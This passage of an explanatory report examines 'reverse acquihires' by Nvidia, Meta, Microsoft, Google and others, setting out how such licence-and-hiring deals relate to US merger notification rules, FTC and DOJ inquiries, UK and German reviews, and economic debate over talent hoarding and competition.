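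### How the outcomes look to investors, staff and competitors

These deals have paid investors and many employees well and quickly. Groq had raised money at a valuation of nearly $7 billion a few months earlier, so the $20 billion figure almost tripled the value of its shares on paper. Groq had also never organised a way for staff to sell their shares. Axios concluded, "Everyone gets paid. A lot." Scale's shareholders received billions, and the company still operates. Startups often fail without paying their common shareholders anything, so an uneven payout can still be better than the likely alternative.

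Critics are more concerned with what the startup can still do. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein wrote that a non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive" while Groq's leaders moved to Nvidia, as quoted in DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia seals tech licensing deal with AI startup Groq, hires key execs*. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic US senators, wrote to Nvidia that the deal would give it "all of Groq's assets". That overstates the contract, since Groq kept its products and customers. But Groq, which once designed chips to compete with Nvidia's, now plans to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, Downing reported. These racks use technology that Groq itself developed.

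Inflection also stopped trying to build leading models, and Scale lost its largest customer. So the critics are mostly right about competition, even though three of the five startups were still independent businesses when last reported on. Their case on pay is weaker, because Cognition and Groq both offered terms that covered staff who stayed. But those terms were voluntary, and former employees had no part in negotiating them. Many people accept lower salaries at a startup in return for shares. If they come to expect that a buyer can hire the founders and let the board decide what the other shareholders receive, they have good reason to ask for higher salaries or for contracts that treat a licence deal as a sale.

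## Merger review and the scrutiny of reverse acquihires

In the United States, the HSR Act requires companies to give the government time to examine most large acquisitions before they close. *Premerger notification and waiting period*, the relevant section of the U.S. Code, applies to acquisitions of another company's "voting securities or assets". Reverse acquihires can avoid this process because the buyer arguably acquires neither.

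### What companies must notify

Since February 2026, a deal may need notification if it leaves the buyer holding voting shares or assets worth more than $133.9 million. The threshold was $126.4 million when Meta, Google and Nvidia made their deals with Scale, Windsurf and Groq. For deals worth up to $535.5 million, notification is generally required only if one company has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million, as Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds* explains. Larger deals may need notification whatever the companies' size.

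Both companies notify the FTC and the DOJ, then wait 30 days before closing, according to Thompson Hine's *FTC Announces Annual Adjustment to HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026*. If the agencies want to look more closely, they issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait. They issued one for an average of 2.7% of notified deals between fiscal years 2004 and 2024, according to ICLE, a research centre that opposes wider notification rules.

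The maximum penalty for failing to notify is $53,088 a day, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026). A full year at that rate costs $19.4 million, or about 0.1% of the $17 billion that Nvidia agreed to pay Groq. A large buyer therefore has little to fear from the fine itself. Staying outside the process saves the buyer time and avoids the risk that the agencies sue to block the deal before it closes.

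### Why a stake, a licence and hiring can fall outside

The FTC's rules define voting securities as those that let their owner vote for a company's directors, either now or after conversion into other shares, which excludes shares that can never carry a vote. Shares that could later convert into voting ones count as voting securities, but the rules exempt their purchase until the owner converts them.

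For merger review, Meta's lack of voting rights in Scale matters more than the 49% size of its stake. Holding half of the votes counts as control under the rules, but a buyer may have to notify regulators of a much smaller voting stake if its value exceeds the threshold. If Meta's $14.3 billion of Scale shares had carried votes, it would normally have had to notify regulators of the purchase. The conflicting accounts of Meta's voting rights are legally important because the deal would have been much harder to keep outside the Act if Meta had received votes and then passed them to Alexandr Wang, as one early report suggested.

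The FTC office that administers the HSR rules does not treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset, whatever the buyer pays for it. The law firm memo HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes this position as long-standing. Buying an exclusive licence, however, can count as buying an asset.

Hiring a startup's staff also falls outside merger review, even when they are its most important people. ICLE points to section 6 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, which states that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". Each person can refuse an employer's offer. Nvidia and Groq relied on these positions and closed their deal without filing a merger notification.

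### The avoidance rule and section 7

*Transactions or devices for avoidance* (16 CFR 801.90, 2010) requires the agencies to disregard any device meant to avoid notification and to apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction". FTC staff say they first ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying a filing, and then whether the companies had to notify the agencies of the real transaction. A company that deliberately buys shares worth slightly less than the threshold breaks no rule, because the real transaction is also below the threshold.

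The closest precedent to Meta's stake is Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical subsidiary, which began with a non-voting share. In March 2016 Toshiba urgently needed money from the sale and did not want to wait for merger review. Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options over the rest of the subsidiary, while a shell company bought all the voting shares for $900. Canon exercised its options after the review. The agencies argued that Toshiba had in effect sold the subsidiary in March, and in 2019 the two companies each paid $2.5 million to settle.

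Like Canon, Meta paid billions for nonvoting shares, but the deals are only partly alike. Canon was always going to own the whole subsidiary, and the shell company had nothing to gain from running it well. Scale's other shareholders, by contrast, kept 51% of a working business. The cases would be much more alike if Meta had an option to buy them out.

HSF Kramer argues that past cases do not fit a licence combined with hiring. The defendants in those cases used a stand-in to hold shares or split one purchase into steps, but still ended up with the shares, whereas Nvidia does not own Groq. The firm accepts that a licence can be non-exclusive in name only, for example if the startup dissolves after granting it.

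The FTC staff's test of motive is less favourable to buyers. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* defends the deals partly because the buyer can put new staff to work faster than after a traditional acquisition. If the time saved is the time merger review would have taken, the staff would treat that benefit as avoidance of review. The staff give tax as an example of a legitimate motive, but tax does not obviously explain Nvidia's choice. Nvidia could also have deducted goodwill if it had bought Groq's assets, but it would have had to report that purchase for merger review.

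Even if the government proved the motive, it would still have to show that Nvidia in substance acquired voting shares or assets, and the FTC's own position is that a non-exclusive licence and a group of new employees are neither. The government could argue from the $14.4 billion of goodwill that Nvidia recorded, because US accounting rules let a company record goodwill only when it acquires a business. But accounting rules and merger rules define an acquisition differently, so the goodwill would be helpful evidence at most.

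Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the deal required notification, and the agencies can use it after a deal has closed. It also covers non-voting stock, which makes it the more natural tool for challenging Meta's stake in Scale. The remedy is difficult because, although a court can order Meta to sell its shares, it cannot order engineers to return to a former employer.

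### The US response

US agencies have opened inquiries into at least four reverse acquihires. The FTC was already examining Microsoft's deal with Inflection when Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Peter Welch wrote to the FTC and DOJ in July 2024 about Amazon's deal with Adept. Within a week, the press reported that the FTC was informally examining that deal too. A February 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office describes both inquiries and the DOJ's inquiry into Google's deal with Character.AI.

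| Deal | Agency | When the inquiry became public | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | FTC | June 2024 | No outcome announced |
| Amazon and Adept | FTC | July 2024 | No outcome announced |
| Google and Character.AI | DOJ | May 2025 | Under way in February 2026, according to the senators |
| Nvidia and Groq | DOJ | September 2026 | No conclusion when reported |

No authority has announced an investigation of Meta's stake in Scale. HSF Kramer's May 2026 review of penalties under rule 801.90 includes none for a reverse acquihire.

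Officials began to speak more openly about the deals in January 2026. FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the agency could examine talent deals that had not been reported to regulators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). A day later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to check whether the deals were attempts to avoid merger review. He ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said guidance might follow, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026).

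On 4 February, Warren, Wyden and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the two agencies to scrutinise the Scale, Windsurf and Groq deals, and to block or reverse any that broke the law. In March, Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether it had structured the Groq deal to avoid scrutiny. ICLE's *Acquihires and Antitrust* notes that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, called acquihires a "red flag" that month.

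On 25 March 2026, the FTC and DOJ asked the public how to improve the premerger notification system, including whether the current rules adequately cover licences, acquihires and reverse acquihires. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes deals that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The next day, the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026).

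These two statements partly conflict. If the deals already broke rule 801.90, the agencies could seek penalties without changing the rules. Their question about the rules suggests that they were unsure of winning such a case. A new rule on reverse acquihires would probably need evidence that unnotified deals had done harm, because in February a federal court struck down the FTC's expanded notification form. ICLE writes that the court found the agencies had not shown that the form's benefits outweighed its costs.

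The New York Times made the Groq inquiry public on 9 September, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The DOJ had opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the DOJ could seek fines but was unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. The DOJ might also find no wrongdoing, according to Wallstreetcn's *规避反垄断审查？英伟达被美司法部调查* (2026).

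Nvidia's spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc points out that this comment defends the deal's result but does not explain why Nvidia structured the deal as it did.

### Nvidia's deal with Poolside

In August 2026 Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license the models of Poolside, a startup that builds AI for writing software. Nvidia would also invest $1 billion in the company and hire more than 100 of its employees. By then the FTC's chairman had publicly questioned such deals, two senators had written to Nvidia about its deal with Groq, and the DOJ had been investigating the Groq deal for months.

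The scrutiny did not stop Nvidia from planning another deal of the same kind. One deal is weak evidence about deterrence in general, since companies rarely announce the deals they abandon, and Nvidia can take legal risks that a smaller buyer might avoid. The $1 billion investment may bring part of the deal into merger review. If Nvidia buys voting shares with it, the purchase would be far above the threshold, and Nvidia would normally have to notify regulators.

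Nvidia can also face investigation when it buys a company outright. The DOJ is reportedly examining its $13 billion acquisition of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. A reverse acquihire at least lets the buyer start working with the new team during an investigation.

### The UK, Germany and the European Union

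UK law made it easier for the CMA to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, because the CMA's power to review a deal does not depend on whether the buyer acquired voting shares or assets. It can review any deal that brings two "enterprises" (all or part of the activities of a business) under common ownership or control. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market, and whether Inflection's work had continued inside Microsoft.

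Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", meaning inputs for its own business, and that Inflection still controlled the future of Pi. The CMA found that the team had carried on Inflection's consumer AI work at Microsoft. It concluded that the core team and its know-how would have made the deal a merger even without the licence. The CMA had not considered an acquihire of this kind before, according to the law firm Weil.

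For the CMA to review the deal, the companies' combined UK business also had to be large enough. The CMA estimated that Microsoft and Inflection together received more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites, with Inflection adding at most five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. A buyer with a smaller position in chatbots could have escaped review, since few AI startups have enough UK revenue to meet the alternative test.

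In September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal. Pi had very few UK users and had struggled to gain more. Competitors did not see its focus on emotional intelligence as a serious threat, and they could easily have copied its features. Inflection had only begun developing a service for businesses, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard about found its models more attractive than established alternatives. The CMA took a broad view of what counts as a merger but required evidence that this one would harm competition.

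Germany's Federal Cartel Office reached a similar view of the deal in November 2024. It considered that hiring almost all of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology amounted to a merger. But the office had no power to review the deal because Inflection did not have substantial operations in Germany.

The European Commission normally reviews only deals between companies with large revenues, which most AI startups lack. It therefore depends on member states to refer smaller deals. Several states asked it to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that states cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The states then withdrew their requests, and the Commission made no decision on the deal.

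WilmerHale notes that in August 2025 the outgoing head of the Commission's competition department said the Commission was still encouraging member states to refer acquihires. This can work only if at least one state's own law covers the deal. The German finding shows how easily a deal involving a startup with few local operations can fall outside a state's law.

### The argument over harm

The senators object that what they call "de facto mergers" concentrate talent and technology in a few companies, which could raise prices and slow innovation. Meador is concerned that a company may hire people mainly to keep them from its rivals. He described this as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor", according to Proskauer's *FTC Focus Antitrust Spotlight on Acqui-Hires, Noncompetes*. MLex's *US FTC's Meador says acqui-hires lead to fewer breakthrough innovations* reports that he has also argued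 that acquihires lead to fewer breakthrough innovations.

*Startup Acquisitions: Acquihires and Talent Hoarding*, by the economists Jean-Michel Benkert, Igor Letina and Shuo Liu, models how such hoarding can arise when two competing companies can each acquire a startup that works in a different market. The deal removes no direct competitor, but it can still move talent to where it produces less, because each company also wants to stop the other from getting the team.

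Suppose a team would earn $10 million at its startup. Either of two large companies would gain $12 million by hiring it, but $8 million of that would come from taking business from the other. Each company would pay more than the startup is worth, even though the two companies together would gain only $4 million. If a company expects its rival to hire the team otherwise, it would pay up to $20 million, because hiring the team would gain it $12 million and avoid an $8 million loss.

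Talent hoarding may explain some very high prices, but a high price does not prove that a particular buyer was hoarding, because a buyer would also pay a lot for a team it expected to be extremely productive. Customers may also benefit if the buyer uses the team to offer better or cheaper products. The evidence on Inflection suggests that Microsoft was not hoarding talent in the strict sense, since the CMA found that the team continued its work there. There is no comparable official finding for Meta, Google or Nvidia.

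ICLE argues that a reverse acquihire harms competition only if the startup was a significant competitor and the deal removes it. Because the deal's structure alone doesn't establish either condition, ICLE wants the agencies to prove harm case by case under section 7. It also cites a study by Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman, which found that technology acquisitions from 2010 to 2020 did not shield the largest technology companies from potential competition. The study is limited evidence about reverse acquihires because it covers an earlier period and deals in which the buyer acquired the company, not just hired its team.

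ICLE's case for workers' freedom is stronger. Engineers at a startup benefit when large companies compete to hire them, and a rule that made group hiring slow or risky would weaken their bargaining position. But the agencies could require merger notification only when a buyer pays a startup more than the threshold and hires much of its staff at the same time. That would affect far fewer employers than ICLE's warning about ordinary licences and job offers implies.

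ICLE and Senators Warren and Blumenthal use a similar test for whether a licence leaves a startup in business. ICLE accepts that a deal can be an acquisition in substance if the startup can no longer offer rivals equivalent access on commercially meaningful terms. The senators argue that this has happened at Groq, because its technology will lose value to other companies without the engineers who were improving it. Their argument will look much stronger if no other chipmaker finds Groq's designs worth licensing.
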